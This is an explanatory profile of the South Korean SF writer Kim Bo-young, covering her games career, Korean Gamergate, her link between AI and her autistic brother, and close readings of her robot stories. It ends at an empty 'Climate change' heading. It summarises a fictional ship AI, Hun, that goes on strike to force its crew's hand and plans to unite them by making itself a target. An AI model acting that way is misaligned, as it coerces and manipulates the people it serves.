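# Kim Bo-young on artificial intelligence, technology and writing science fiction

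## Who is Kim Bo-young, and where has she set out her views?

Kim Bo-young (김보영, born 1975) is a South Korean writer of science fiction (SF, the usual abbreviation in Korean and the one Kim uses). Robots and artificial intelligences are central characters in many of her stories, and for years she earned part of her living from computer games. She has won the annual South Korean SF Award more than once, and English-language readers know her mostly through two collections published in 2021. She has set out her views on artificial intelligence, technology and writing SF in a few interviews and essays, some recorded talks, and a book on writing published in November 2025.

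### Career and prizes

Before turning to fiction, Kim worked as a developer, screenwriter and graphic designer at Garam & Baram, a Korean game company that has since closed. She also took consulting jobs until 2016 in narrative design, which determines how a player moves through a story. In *Interview with Kim Bo-Young* (2021), she told the literary critic Lim that a game script works like a museum guide. The writer calculates how far players will travel and how much time and effort the route will take, then places signs so that they don't get lost. Her story "Scripter" (2008), about telling an AI from a human inside a game, draws on her experience in games.

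Most biographies start her literary career in 2004, when her novella *The Experience of Touch* won the first Korean Science & Technology Creative Writing Award. The jury's decision was unanimous, according to The Korea Society's *Author Talks*. She was still working in games at the time, according to KLWAVE's official author entry, *Kim Bo-Young*. Kim (2024), in *Korean SF is Always Korean*, dates her first published SF story to 2002. The two dates need not conflict, because a literary "debut" in Korea usually means a prize or another formal entry, and a writer may well have published before it. She published a two-volume story collection in 2010 and her first novel, *The Seven Executioners*, in 2013.

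Sources differ on how many times she has won the SF Award. The biographical note published with Lim's interview gives the number as three. The same note accompanies her 2024 essay, so the two count as one source. The publisher's notes to her 2025 book, which appear on the bookshop page Librairie Coréenne's *The Thoughts and Writings of Science Fiction Writers*, list two grand prizes. Three winning titles are on record: *The Seven Executioners* in the novel category, and "The World's Fastest Person" (2014) and "How Alike Are We" (2017) in the category for shorter fiction. Both figures can be right if one of the three was a lesser award than the grand prize. This seems the most likely explanation, and would give her three SF Awards in addition to the 2004 prize.

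She also advised on the script of Bong Joon-ho's SF film *Snowpiercer* (2013). Her work was slow to reach English readers. The magazine *Clarkesworld* ran "An Evolutionary Myth" in 2015, and HarperCollins acquired the rights to three of her novels in 2019, according to KLWAVE. Wolfe noted in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews I’m Waiting for You and Other Stories* (2021) that two collections then appeared within weeks of each other, when Korean films and television series were far more visible abroad than Korean fiction.

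The title story of Kim's *I'm Waiting for You* (HarperVoyager) began as a private commission from a man who wanted to propose to his girlfriend, and its first version was a cassette tape in his voice. *On the Origin of Species and Other Stories* (Kaya Press) was longlisted for the 2021 US National Book Award for Translated Literature. Her publisher calls Kim the first Korean SF writer to be nominated for the award, though "nominated" somewhat overstates a longlisting. The collection's robot story dates from the early 2000s, according to the publisher, so Kim had worked out her best-known machine characters long before AI became news in Korea. A third book in English, the novella *A Plagued Sea*, came out in August 2026.

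That autumn Kim was due back at Les Utopiales, an SF festival in Nantes that had also invited her in 2023. Lhisbei's *Utopiales 2026* gives the festival's dates as 29 October to 1 November. Lee (2026), in *Korean sci-fi writers bring imaginative worlds to major French festival*, reported that Kim and two other Korean authors, Park Seo-ryeon and Dolgi Min, would take part in seven of its 124 programmes and then meet readers at a Paris bookshop on 2 November. An Italian magazine interview followed on 11 November. In early December Pereira Lima (2026), in *Avenida Paulista recebe duas escritoras de destaque da literatura sul-coreana*, announced free events with readers in São Paulo for Kim and Kim Choyeop.

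Kim Bo-young can be confused with another novelist, Kim Choyeop (also spelled Kim Cho-yeop), because their names are similar and critics discuss them together. For example, *노출된 몸과 소멸하는 자아* (이, 2024) compares a Kim Choyeop novel about contamination by an alien organism with a Kim Bo-young novel in which robots and humans harm each other and must still find a way to coexist.

### What "AI" meant to her readers

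The public meaning of "AI" in South Korea changed at least twice while Kim was writing about it. The first change came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. Go is a board game with a large professional following in Korea, and many people had thought it too intricate for a computer to master so soon. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and from playing against itself, and it could only play Go. Koreans still speak of the "AlphaGo shock", and for some years afterwards they associated "AI" with machines that beat people at something they are proud of.

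Lim lists three events behind "How Alike Are We", a story about an AI in a human body: the AlphaGo shock, the sinking of the Sewol ferry in 2014 and the revival of Korean feminism from 2015. Kim doesn't mention the AlphaGo match in her long reply about how she wrote the story. She had set out to reverse an old SF device, the human in a mechanical body, and got stuck on why an AI would want to become human. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the story as her response to AlphaGo, though readers in 2017 may naturally have connected the two.

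In that interview, published in October 2021, Lim brought up the metaverse, meaning shared virtual worlds, as the next big technology. The second change came with ChatGPT in November 2022, when "AI" also came to mean generative AI, systems that produce text, images or sound on request and that anyone could use at home. *한국 SF의 인공지능과 공감의 아포리아* (이, August 2025) studies Korean SF stories about robots and the care of old people, and argues that humans and machines can form a meaningful relationship even though complete empathy between them is impossible.

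Librairie Coréenne's *The wonderful world of silicon* shows that Lee Sedol, now a former professional Go player, has lent his name to the publicity for an anthology of SF about technology and society. Lee's newspaper report on the Nantes festival ends with a notice that generative AI was used to help publish it. Kim's readers in 2021 could think of AI as a Go player or a character in a story, but by 2025 it was also a tool that could write stories. Anyone comparing what Kim said in 2021 with what she wrote in 2025 has to allow for this change.

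### Korean Gamergate

The year of the AlphaGo match, 2016, was a turning point for Kim for another reason. A voice actress who worked on a video game tweeted a picture of a T-shirt that read "Girls Do Not Need A Prince". Male gamers protested, and she lost her job. The affair became known as Korean Gamergate, after the earlier harassment campaign against women in gaming in the West.

In the account Kim gave Lim, gamers flooded companies with demands to remove the work of feminists. They defined the term loosely, and also labelled as feminists, and targeted, people who objected that this was no reason to take down someone's work. Illustrators suffered most, since many were women on part-time subcontracts without the protection of labour law, and a number of companies removed their pictures, hoping to calm things down. Each removal brought more complaints, and the campaign spread to other creative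 industries.

Kim says she suddenly had to stop everything she was working on, but she doesn't say whether companies dropped her or she withdrew. It is also a little unclear how much income she lost. At one point in the interview she calls narrative design her main source of income at the time, ahead of fiction, and at another she says it supplemented her income. Her paid work in games ended in 2016.

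The quarrel about T-shirts and game art also changed what she was writing. "How Alike Are We", one of her most admired stories about a machine mind, was almost due for an anthology of stories set in the solar system, but it struck her as superficial. She told the publisher that she couldn't let it appear as it stood, and rewrote it under deadline, sending her editor one chapter at a time. The new version owes a good deal to the quarrel, and draws on her bafflement at how quickly hatred can spread in a closed environment.

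"Paradoxically, 2016 was a breakout year for the Korean SF market", Kim says. By her account, Korean publishers responded to the affair by taking a serious interest in feminism, and soon noticed that most feminist utopias and dystopias were SF. Critics and publishers looked again at Korea's existing SF writers. General readers, most of them women, started reading the genre, and many new writers began to publish.

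The available figures fit this story but don't prove it. Yang (2024), in *Every Possible Thing Bar One*, reports that women made up 66.1 percent of the readers of Korean SF. On the SF sales list for 2022, Kim Choyeop was first and third, Cheon Seonran second and Kim Bo-young sixth, with foreign authors fourth and fifth. But Yang traces the new Korean SF to the "feminism reboot" of 2015, a year before the T-shirt, and the publishing industry's research institute made the "SF surge" a keyword only for 2019. Without a figure for women readers before 2016, nobody can say how much of the change came from Gamergate and how much was already under way. There is some support for Kim Bo-young's claim that the newcomers were readers of general fiction. In the notes to her 2025 book, the publisher attributes the recent bestsellers to such readers rather than to a new public versed in science.

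By then, academic critics were interpreting the machines in her fiction this way. 허 (2021), in *‘일할 수 없는 몸’을 전유하는 페미니스트 SF의 상상력*, reads her robot and AI stories as feminist SF about disabled people, queer people and women. 허 argues that a society built around work treats their bodies as unable to work and so denies them full citizenship.

### Her interviews, essays and book

Lim's interview appeared in *Korean Literature Now*, a magazine of the Literature Translation Institute of Korea, the state body that also announced Kim's trip to Nantes and supported the French edition of her book. Three days after it came out, Kim gave a lecture in Seoul on how fantasy can show reality more exactly than realism does (Seoul Mediacity Biennale's *Navigating Back and Forth Between Reality and Fantasy*, 2021). The most recent long conversation is Baroli's *Kim Bo-young* (2026), the Italian interview of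 November. In its headline, Kim says she could not have answered its questions had martial law succeeded in South Korea. Along with her essay, her book and a filmed talk, these are the main record of her non-fiction.

| Date | Item | Kind of source | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2021 | Interview in *Korean Literature Now*, by Lim | Magazine interview, English translation by Sung Ryu | Her stories, AI, games, ethics |
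| 9 October 2021 | Lecture at the Seoul Mediacity Biennale | Video with the organiser's summary | Fantasy, SF and reality |
| 3 June 2024 | "Korean SF is Always Korean", by Kim | Her own essay, English translation by Victoria Caudle | What is Korean about Korean SF |
| 20 November 2025 | *SF 작가의 사유와 글쓰기*, on sale at Librairie Coréenne | Her own book, 232 pages | How to write SF |
| 16 April 2026 | *Author Talks*, from The Korea Society | Video conversation | Her career |
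| 11 November 2026 | Interview in *Panorama*, by Baroli | Magazine interview in Italian | SF, democracy, martial law, memory |

The 2021 interview and the 2025 book are the most important sources for Kim's views on AI. In the interview, Lim asked what artificial intelligence was to her, and she replied that it was the way she understands her family. The book, whose title means roughly "An SF Writer's Thinking and Writing", is her first on method. It covers what to do before, during and after writing, draws on her own practice instead of literary theory, and includes advice on when a robot belongs in a story. The interview predates ChatGPT and the book came out three years after it, so comparing them is useful. The comparison is imperfect because a critic chose the interview questions, while Kim chose the book's subjects.

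The book's English extracts on the bookshop's page read like machine translation, as do the publisher's notes around them, which call Kim "he". An argument that depends on a single English word from the extracts would therefore be unreliable.

Kim had worse trouble with the editing of an essay for an American magazine, which had asked her to write about the works that influenced her as an SF writer. She first thought of Hermann Hesse's novel *Demian* and a set of Korean and Japanese comics, including *Robot King*, a Korean series begun in 1977 and the first SF she ever read, and Tezuka Osamu's *Astro Boy*. Her translator suggested titles that Americans would know. Kim agreed, on condition that she could present them as works she *liked* rather than as influences, and put the American novelist Octavia Butler's *Wild Seed* on the new list. The editing removed that distinction. Butler then appeared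 as one of Kim's influences on her English Wikipedia page, on the cover of a Taiwanese edition and in an Italian interviewer's question. Kim asked for a correction. By her account, Korean readers first met Butler's work in 2011, nine years after Kim's own first SF story.

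## What does she mean when she says AI is how she understands her family?

In two of Kim's stories, "How Alike Are We" and "On My Way to You", an AI resolves a catastrophe in human society. Lim found it odd that both AIs follow strict mathematics and logic yet end up "on the side of good, not evil", and asked Kim what artificial intelligence was to her. Kim warned that her answer might not be what Lim expected: "Artificial intelligence is the way I understand my family."

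She meant her older brother above all. He has a mild developmental disability that she says can be categorised as Asperger's, which doctors now usually treat as part of autism. He was her first friend, and she learned about society through him. As she grew up, it troubled her that the world didn't understand him or notice that he existed, even though there were so many people like him.

Kim connects her brother with machines because, she says, he does not judge. In her view, neurotypical people (those who aren't autistic or otherwise unusual in how their minds developed) judge even when they say they don't, so they have no idea what it is like never to judge. She also finds the logical reasoning of an AI "not unlike" the way someone with Asperger's thinks. She projects these qualities onto her AI characters, which makes their personalities easy and enjoyable for her to imagine.

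Her remark about family is therefore mainly about how she writes, not a theory of computers. Writers usually have to guess what a machine mind would be like, but Kim starts from her brother, whom she has known all her life. She also says that the gaze of her machines reflects her own sense of disconnection from the world, which she attributes to having been socialised through him. The AIs in her fiction draw on both her brother and herself.

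Kim then declined the compliment in Lim's question, saying she doesn't think her AIs are ethical. They are "simply logical in a way that humans aren't", and people sometimes mistake this for ethics. For example, an AI in a story might share out food equally because it cares about fairness, or only because it has no favourites. Kim's AIs are of the second kind, and the same reasoning may not produce an admirable result next time.

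Her answer leaves a gap, because logic can find the best way to reach a goal but can't supply the goal. An AI with no favourites could be just as impartial if it let everyone starve. In "How Alike Are We", the people who built the AI gave it the goal of managing emergencies, so some of the goodness that Lim noticed may be theirs.

### The plot of "How Alike Are We"

The narrator is the crisis-management computer of a supply ship. Its name is Hun in Korean, but NOON in the review of the English translation by Wyant, in *Clarkesworld #157, October 2019*. What follows gives away the ending, and the magazine has the full translation online for anyone who wants to read it first.

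The ship is on its way to Europa, a moon of Jupiter, when it receives a distress call from Titan, a moon of Saturn. The crew turn round to deliver relief supplies and start to quarrel on the way. Hun goes on strike, demanding that they transfer its mind into an artificial human body on board and treat it as their equal. Hun loses much of its memory in the transfer, including the reason for its demand. Personal Anthology's *‘How Alike Are We’ by Kim Bo-Young* quotes the line "There's something I can't see" and calls the story partly a twist on detective fiction. Hun is the detective, and the missing clue is a gap in its own knowledge.

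The crew think that Hun longs to be human, and some of them beat it, lock it up and try to rape it because of this. The captain, Lee Jin-seo, also ties Hun up at first, but the two become allies because both want to get the supplies to Titan. The navigator opposes every plan the captain makes for the delivery, and two other crew members side with him. Hun can't understand why. Just before they mutiny, it asks the captain whether she did something wrong before coming aboard. She replies that plenty of men won't listen to a woman.

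Hun couldn't see this because a South Korean official who believed that sexism did not exist had erased all information about it from Hun's data. When Hun put the crew together, it matched them by language and nationality but didn't consider how many were women. Many readers learn only at this point that the captain and the programmer who supports her are women, and that the other main crew members are men.

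We also learn that Hun wanted a body because it was following its manual, which predicted that the crew would unite against a machine in human form. The plan failed because the captain took Hun's side. At the end, Hun leaves its borrowed body in her arms and takes the supplies down to Titan in the landing craft.

Kim's phrase "simply logical" fits this last decision well. As 허 explains, even the captain has given up on the delivery as too dangerous and unlikely to work, but Hun insists on going as long as there might be someone to save. Hun has a backup and doesn't need to come back, so going is much less of a sacrifice than it would be for a human. 허 nevertheless concludes that Hun has become the most human character in the story, pointing to the relief and satisfaction it feels at being able to deliver the supplies. Those feelings are hard to reconcile with a character that is only logical.

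The earlier plan also fits the phrase, and it shows why Kim was right to say that her AIs only sometimes look ethical. Hun tried to restore harmony by giving frightened people someone to hate. It chose itself as the victim, which makes the scheme look noble, but the same reasoning would have worked equally well with anyone else as the victim.

### How the story came about

Kim got stuck on why an AI in a human body would have wanted to become human. The only reason she could think of was that humans can easily do things that machines can't. It didn't convince her, and she put the story aside for a long time. In the finished version, Hun doesn't want to be human, but the crew mistakenly assumes he has the motive that Kim found unconvincing.

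She found her answer while she and her family were watching *The Masked Singer*, a television show in which viewers try to identify disguised singers. The others were guessing the singer's name, age or profession, but her brother wanted to know whether the singer was a man or a woman. Kim thought people could tell this instantly only because they rely on countless stereotypes, such as short people being female and deep-voiced people being male. She concluded that her brother had trouble perceiving gender because he doesn't stereotype, and that an AI would have the same trouble.

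After that the story developed quickly, until Korean Gamergate led her to rewrite it. Kim doesn't say which scenes she added, though the mutiny and the violence against Hun seem likely candidates.

### Does an AI have any reason to tell genders apart?

Kim argues that AIs have no gender because they don't reproduce sexually, and so have no reason to distinguish between genders. She calls this argument "a logical conclusion". She adds that humans immediately assign one of two genders even to an AI that says it has none.

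The last step doesn't follow, because a being without a gender may still need to know about other people's. Hun's job, for example, was to keep a crew working together, and it failed because it knew nothing about how the men treated the women. The evening in front of the television doesn't support the step either. Kim's brother wanted to know the singer's gender but found it hard to tell. His difficulty suggests that an AI might be bad at recognising gender, not that it would have no reason to try.

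Kim told Lim in the interview that an AI is blind to gender because of what an AI is. In the story, however, an official has to create that blindness by deleting data, and there would be little point in doing so if a machine couldn't use the data. The story's explanation is better, because an AI that learns from human records will also learn about gender unless someone removes that information.

Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do learn from human records. In the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. An English sentence about a captain will often soon need "he" or "she", and a model predicts better if it has learned which jobs, voices and builds writers usually give to men and to women. Kim noticed the same associations while watching television. Telling genders apart is therefore useful to a language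 model for a reason unrelated to reproduction.

Her argument doesn't hold for language models, though it may still hold for a mind built without human examples. But Kim was explaining the premise of a story, a year before ChatGPT came out, and made no prediction about real systems.

The premise also works particularly well in Korean. Korean nouns have no masculine and feminine forms, as Kim pointed out to Lim, so a writer can delay revealing a character's gender or never reveal it. She expects this to cause translators increasing trouble as Korean literature reaches more readers abroad. A model trained on Korean would also have fewer grammatical clues to gender than one trained on English, though names and descriptions would still provide plenty.

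### What Hun's ignorance does for the reader

Kang Eun-gyo and Kim Eun-ju (2020), in *한국 SF와 페미니즘의 동시대적 조우*, argue that Hun's ignorance makes sexism look strange. Critics call this technique defamiliarisation, which means describing something familiar as if nobody had seen it before. American feminist SF of the 1970s often did this by imagining societies without sexism or without two genders. Kim Bo-young instead imagines a future as sexist as present-day South Korea, with a narrator who has never heard of sexism and has to work it out from the evidence.

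Many readers will make a mistake too, taking the captain and the programmer for men, because the story at first gives the characters' jobs and temperaments but not their genders. When they learn otherwise, they have to reconsider the plot and their own assumptions. Kang and Kim Eun-ju compare this with what many Korean women described after a 2016 murder near Gangnam Station in Seoul, when the world they thought they knew suddenly looked different.

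The title comes from a remark by Hun. Hun says that humans can guess whether someone else has a self only by asking how much the other resembles them, and that this is merely a habit. The two scholars see the same habit behind the men's treatment of both Hun and the captain. If men are the standard for being a person, a woman and a machine both count as departures from it. The captain falls into the habit too when she protects Hun because she identifies with it. She later realises that she has not been seeing Hun for what it is, and apologises.

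On its way down to Titan, Hun describes the people there as those who resemble it. Kang and Kim Eun-ju read this as an acceptance of difference. The words more simply suggest that Hun has come to feel it belongs with humans. Wyant, who may have meant the same line, was delighted that the last sentence contradicts everything the AI had asserted until then.

Kang and Kim Eun-ju also conclude that nobody can respect differences between people without being aware of gender. This makes Hun a poor model, and 허 gives an example. Hun reported that the captain was oversensitive, distrusted the crew and lacked warmth and drive. In fact, the captain was protecting herself from men who threatened her, and was so tense that she slept near the passageway. 허 connects Hun's error to the argument, made by feminist philosophers of science such as Sandra Harding, that supposedly objective knowledge often reflects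 the viewpoint of those in power.

The report is also a problem for Kim's account of her AIs as characters that don't judge. Hun isn't prejudiced against women, but it judges the captain unfairly, counting her caution as a flaw because it doesn't know what she has to be cautious about.

### The objection to comparing autistic people with machines

Calling autistic people robotic is an old insult. It implies that they have no feelings, and people may find it easier to mistreat someone they think has none, as the crew do with Hun. Kim means her comparison kindly, but it comes close to the same stereotype.

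허, drawing on the disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, notes that literature has usually used disability as a symbol for something else, such as deficiency, damage or a colonised country. 허 does not direct this criticism at Kim, whose stories 허 reads as an attack on the whole idea of a normal body. Still, it is fair to ask whether Kim's brother's way of thinking has also become a symbol, in this case for the machine.

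Another difficulty is that Kim Bo-young describes her brother's mind from the outside, and moves quickly from him to how "someone with Asperger's thinks". Autistic people differ a great deal from one another, and many would not recognise themselves in a person who is always logical and never judges. In *사이보그가 되다* ("Becoming a Cyborg"), by contrast, the novelist Kim Choyeop and her co-author Kim Won-young write about disability and technology from their own experience, one with a hearing aid and the other with a wheelchair. For 이문우, who reviewed the book, solidarity depends on understanding what is particular to each person.

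Her own words answer part of this. She never says that her brother lacks feeling. In her account, if anyone lacks something, it is the neurotypical person, who can't imagine what it is like not to judge. She also includes herself in the comparison, since she uses her machines to express her own disconnection as well as his struggles. And she objects that the world fails to notice people like him, whereas the insult dismisses them. But none of this justifies her generalising from one man to everyone with the same diagnosis, which is stereotyping even if it is flattering.

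Her fiction is a better guide to what she means than the interview is. In "On the Origin of Species", set in a world of robots, the robots that behave most like ordinary people are outcasts. They show emotion easily, make jokes and speak indirectly, and the other robots consider them stupid and too emotional for research or administration. In another story from the 2000s, set among people who never sleep, the narrator loses consciousness every day, which others regard as an illness. The narrator refuses treatment because a cure would turn them into someone else.

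## How does she think a writer should use robots and machine minds?

People often ask Kim how to create a world for an SF story, and she often tells them to change just one thing about reality. In extracts from her 2025 book, posted on Librairie Coréenne's page, she says she was surprised to learn that listeners took this as advice to leave the world much as it is. She changes one thing, which she calls the main setting, in order to change everything, and each further change has to follow plausibly from it.

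The publisher's summary explains the name by saying that a story has one main setting just as it has one main character. Kim wants both to be central to the conflict and involved in resolving it. The novella known in English as "The Prophet of Corruption" began with her idea that in the afterlife all living things are a single being. If we are fragments of one being, the obvious conflict is over whether to stay divided. Her protagonist, Naban, wants to reunite with Aman, who is trying to divide.

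Critics already used the word "novum", which the scholar Darko Suvin adapted from the philosopher Ernst Bloch, for the new thing that makes a story SF. In *Write better sci-fi stories with this simple idea*, Walter (2020) gives androids hiding as humans and a world of talking apes as examples, but complains that a novum is dull in itself, however interesting it sounds. Kim likewise warns beginners that a single idea is worthless and that having many doesn't help, because an idea seems fresh to its inventor only in the context of the inventor's own life. Suvin's term helps critics say what makes a story SF, while Kim's prompts the writer to ask what else would have to change.

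The publisher uses the term more loosely, counting Captain America's shield and the gathering of heroes in the *Avengers* films as main settings. Neither changes the world in the way Kim requires. But the publisher's negative example, Joss Whedon's version of *Justice League*, shows why the main setting matters to the ending. That film is also about heroes gathering, and it loses its force once Batman decides to revive Superman, who is strong enough to make the gathering pointless.

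### Wrong about one thing, strict about the rest

Kim says the main setting has to be openly and shamelessly wrong, or the story can't begin. The writer should make everything that doesn't matter to the plot as rigorous as possible. Readers are thrilled both by the boldness of the error and by the care with which the writer develops the world that follows from it. The writer has to know the premise is false and still believe in it completely while working.

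One of her examples is *Quarantine*, by the Australian writer Greg Egan, which is highly regarded as hard SF, the branch of the genre that takes most care over science. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in several possible states at once until someone measures it. Egan supposes that this uncertainty can also affect things on an everyday scale. According to the publisher's summary, this assumption is scientifically incorrect, but there would be no novel without it, and Egan is as scientific as possible about everything else. In "Tower of Babylon", by the American writer Ted Chiang, the universe is a cylinder, so a miner who breaks through the vault of heaven comes out on the ground again, but Chiang describes the building work very realistically.

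Kim's other example is the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship in *Star Wars*. It can fly faster than light because the heroes need it to escape. If it were only scenery, she argues, it would have to obey physics. If a viewer then asked how a ship could outrun light, Kim thinks the real fault would be that the ship had no role in the story, even though the question seemed to be a complaint about the science. A writer who replied that SF needn't make sense would have missed that fault.

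The Falcon doesn't fit her rule well. It isn't the main setting of *Star Wars*, and if one ship can travel faster than light, it would be odd if the ships in the background couldn't. The rule works better as a warning about readers' patience. Readers accept an impossible thing when the plot needs it, but they lose some patience with each one it doesn't need.

Working out a changed world also takes a lot of explaining, and some people find SF difficult. In 2021 Kim told Lim that pleasing SF readers and newcomers together was like meeting two requirements "impossible to satisfy at once". In her book she suggests running two storylines together. *Interstellar* is about a journey into a black hole and also about a father who misses his daughter, so viewers who don't understand the physics can still follow the father's story. She thinks this is why readers understand her story "Between 0 and 1",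 which includes a quantum theory of time travel. A lecturer told her that 90 percent of his students had missed the twist in another of her stories, even though it contains no difficult science.

### What a false premise can say about the future

A main setting that has to be wrong can't be a forecast, so pointing out that the universe isn't a cylinder doesn't refute Chiang. Only the consequences of the setting can be right or wrong, and Kim's rule for them is demanding, because the writer can't adjust them to get the ending she wants.

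Sim Wan-seon's essay on SF and poetry, *SF와 시의 동행과 불화* (2026), explains a similar distinction by the American SF writer Samuel Delany. Realist fiction describes what could happen, fantasy describes what could not, and SF describes what has not happened, which includes things that may yet happen. In Sim's account, SF also makes clear how we get from our world to the story's world. Kim also allows premises that no future discovery will make true, such as a cylindrical universe. She cares more about what follows from a premise than about how the story's world came to be.

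Her method can turn up a consequence that nobody had thought of, but it can't show how likely that consequence is, because the only check on a story's plausibility is whether readers believe it. It also changes one thing at a time, while real societies change in many ways at once. Her rule that the premise must be wrong is awkward to apply to machine minds, since the publisher says only that conscious robots are imaginary at present. If someone built one, Kim would have to replace "wrong" with something like "different from the reader's world".

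### When a robot is only a metaphor

Kim argues that if a robot with a sense of self appeared, the technology behind it would change the world. If the world in a story stays the same, the writer has failed to make the robot real, and it is only a metaphor, which she dismisses as an idea or a daydream. Such novels strike her as realist literature that uses SF for poetic effect.

Suppose a novel is about a family in present-day Seoul that owns a self-aware robot and bullies it. Whoever built the robot could presumably build a million more, which would soon change wages, property law and the care of old people. If the novel shows none of these changes, it is really about a bullied servant.

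Kim also dislikes stories that use robots merely because they have no feelings or because society discriminates against them. The world has plenty of heartless people and victims of discrimination, so she sees no reason to use a robot where a human could play the part. She says a surprising number of contest entries open with the hero shouting an obscenity, as if that gave him a personality. She thinks individuality comes largely from contrast, and a robot that behaves like everyone around it provides no contrast.

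Yet robots have been metaphors from the beginning. As 허 recounts, the Czech playwright Karel Čapek took the word from *robota*, "forced labour", and the robots in his play *R.U.R.* represent the working class. A Korean magazine published a full translation of the play in 1925, and a newspaper soon described artificial humans that would work day and night without food, sleep or complaint. But Čapek's robots also change the world of the play, because they revolt and kill their masters. A robot can be both a metaphor and a working premise, and Kim objects to robots that are only metaphors.

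Sim values metaphor more than Kim does and considers it the main meeting point of SF and poetry. One of the essay's examples, from Delany, is a sentence that describes a red sun high in the sky and a blue one low. It would be nonsense in a realist novel, but an SF reader works out that the planet has two suns. The example rather supports Kim's case, because the reader works this out by taking the words literally.

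### Applying the method to "On the Origin of Species"

Kim's story of a robot society follows the method closely, although 허 dates it to 2005, twenty years before the book. The publisher's summary gives the story's premise as robots with consciousness and a self. The plot also depends on the robots being the only living things they know of, since conscious robots living among humans would make a very different story.

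The robots therefore define a living thing as something that has a will of its own, runs on electricity, contains a chip and comes from a factory. Their biology departments study machines, and "organic" is a term in materials science. The definition is a sensible one for robots to reach if they list what every living thing they have met has in common, though it sounds absurd. Human biologists, who know only the life on one planet, could make the same mistake.

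K, the hero, is a low-status type of robot that seems too emotional for research. K wonders where life came from, and others think K is a fool for believing that a god created it. But a few researchers, including K's colleague Cecil, see K as a pioneer. K starts the field of organic biology. Its researchers discover that organic life depends on oxygen and water, and they get a seed to sprout.

Kim follows real chemistry strictly. Her robot researchers rust when exposed to air and water, as metal does, and they carry on despite having trouble moving. The air and water that plants need damage machines in our world too, so she didn't need to invent a reason for conflict between robots and organic life.

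In a sequel, the laboratory makes a human being. K returns after thirty years away, finds the robots spellbound by it, and feels the attraction too. The human has no motor noise and no seams, and K comes to see every robot as an imperfect copy of it. Convinced that humans will wipe out the robots, K kills what the laboratory has made, although Cecil tries to stop K. 허 concludes that in this world the history of robots came before that of humans. But K's view of robots as copies suggests that earlier humans built the first robots in their own image. That would also explain why the robots worship the human, if those earlier humans had wanted devoted machines.

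The story later grew into the novel that 이 discusses, in which robots and humans choose to coexist. The same main setting has supported both killing and coexistence, so a writer who works out the consequences honestly still has a choice of endings.

### Disability and work

허 connects these robots and AIs with how real societies have decided who is able to work. Under an early nineteenth-century American pension law, a veteran didn't count as disabled just because he had lost a leg, since the test was whether he could do productive work. 허 also cites Byun Hee-soo, a South Korean soldier whom the army discharged as disabled after her gender transition, though nothing about her body prevented her from serving.

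K is in a similar position, since the other robots consider K's type unfit for research, but K founds a new science. 허 argues that being a woman works as a disability for the spaceship captain in "How Alike Are We", because the men's hostility keeps her from doing a job she is able to do. In both stories, the obstacle is other people's beliefs about who can do the work.

Parts of this reading sound like the use of robots that Kim rejects. 허 calls the robots of "On the Origin of Species" an allegory of human beings and takes K's killing as a question about whether people can live with others despite their own vulnerability. Kim could have used human characters if the robots had no other purpose.

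Kim wrote about discrimination against unusual bodies without using robots in "The Fifth Sense" (2002), which 허 also discusses. In this story, everyone communicates in sign language and hearing counts as a supernatural power. People can't talk while carrying things, but nobody calls this a disability. Those who can hear know that rain or the police are coming before anyone else does, so others think they can see the future, and the police treat them as members of a dangerous cult. Humans couldn't replace the robots in "On the Origin of Species", however, because only a machine would have to rust in order to grow a plant.

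### Her brother and the objection to stand-ins

In 2021 Kim told Lim that the gaze of her machines reflects her brother's lifelong struggles. Four years later, she objected to robots that merely stand in for people whom society mistreats. She seems to be criticising her own practice. In the interview she had already said that there were many people like her brother, which is close to the reason she gives in her book for not using a robot.

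Her advice on how to begin a story resolves much of the conflict. She tells beginners to start from whatever makes them laugh, cry or get excited, and to choose SF only if it is the right way to express that. "Between 0 and 1", for example, came from her alarm at competitive schooling. According to the publisher, she also wants writers to decide on a message before they write, but not to aim at it while writing. Her brother's influence comes before the writing, because she got a way of seeing from him. Her objection to stand-ins is about what the machine does in the story. A reader who has never heard of her brother should still see why it has to be a machine.

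This defence works only if the finished stories support it, and "How Alike Are We" is the hardest case. Its AI narrator, Hun, can't see gender. Kim took that idea directly from her brother's difficulty with a masked singer on television, so a human narrator could have had the same difficulty.

### Does "How Alike Are We" pass her test?

Replacing Hun with a man like Kim's brother would break the plot in several places. No official could have deleted sexism from his memory, and the crew would have no reason to doubt that he had a self. The plan to unite the crew against a machine in human form would make no sense, and the last descent to Titan would be close to suicide for a man. No human could play Hun's part, and the main setting still matters to the ending, as Kim requires.

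The story does less well on her demand that a self-aware machine change the whole world. Kang and Kim Eun-ju describe its future Korea as a society in which sexism survives intact, which gives the story its force. Kim Bo-young could reply that the action takes place on one ship, and that prejudice may well outlast the invention of machine minds. She could also point to the deleted data, since having AIs could believably lead a government to decide what they may know. Still, minds like Hun's would surely change more than that. The story easily meets her book's standard for plot but only partly meets its standard for the world around the machine.

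It also contains a small scientific error. Hun tells the captain that humans and bugs share 99 percent of their genetic information, which is roughly right for chimpanzees but much too high for insects. Nothing in the plot depends on this error, so by Kim's own rule the figure should have been correct.

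## What does she say about technology, and did generative AI change it?

The real technology Kim knows best is the computer game. Her clearest remarks on who controls technology came in 2021, when Lim asked her how imagining a game compares with imagining science fiction. Kim replied that the two weren't comparable, because SF is a category based on subject matter. She did compare games with fiction in general, and called them completely different fields that need different talents.

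### Rewards and investors

A game designer influences what people do. Kim told Lim that rewards in a game are simpler and more direct than rewards in life, so "where you position the rewards determines whether users fight or cooperate". For example, if whoever strikes the last blow against a dragon gets all its treasure, players will push one another out of the way, but if everyone who helped gets a share, they will form a team.

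Kim therefore thinks that a game gives its developer a chance to build a utopia, but that the chief executive or the investors spoil it because they want to make money. She gave no example, but a company that sells weapons to its players, for instance, earns more if they keep fighting.

Korean Gamergate largely fits her complaint, though in that case the pressure came from customers. A manager who disagreed with the protesting players might still have removed the women's illustrations to keep those players as customers.

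Her utopia would have a weakness even without investors, because it follows the developer's philosophy and the players don't choose their rewards. A developer with worse ideas could just as easily set the players against one another. People also don't always respond as planned, which is why Hun's plan to unite the crew fails in "How Alike Are We". Kim limited her remark to games, where a developer who makes that kind of mistake can move the treasure and try again. That is much harder to do with a real society.

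### Climate change

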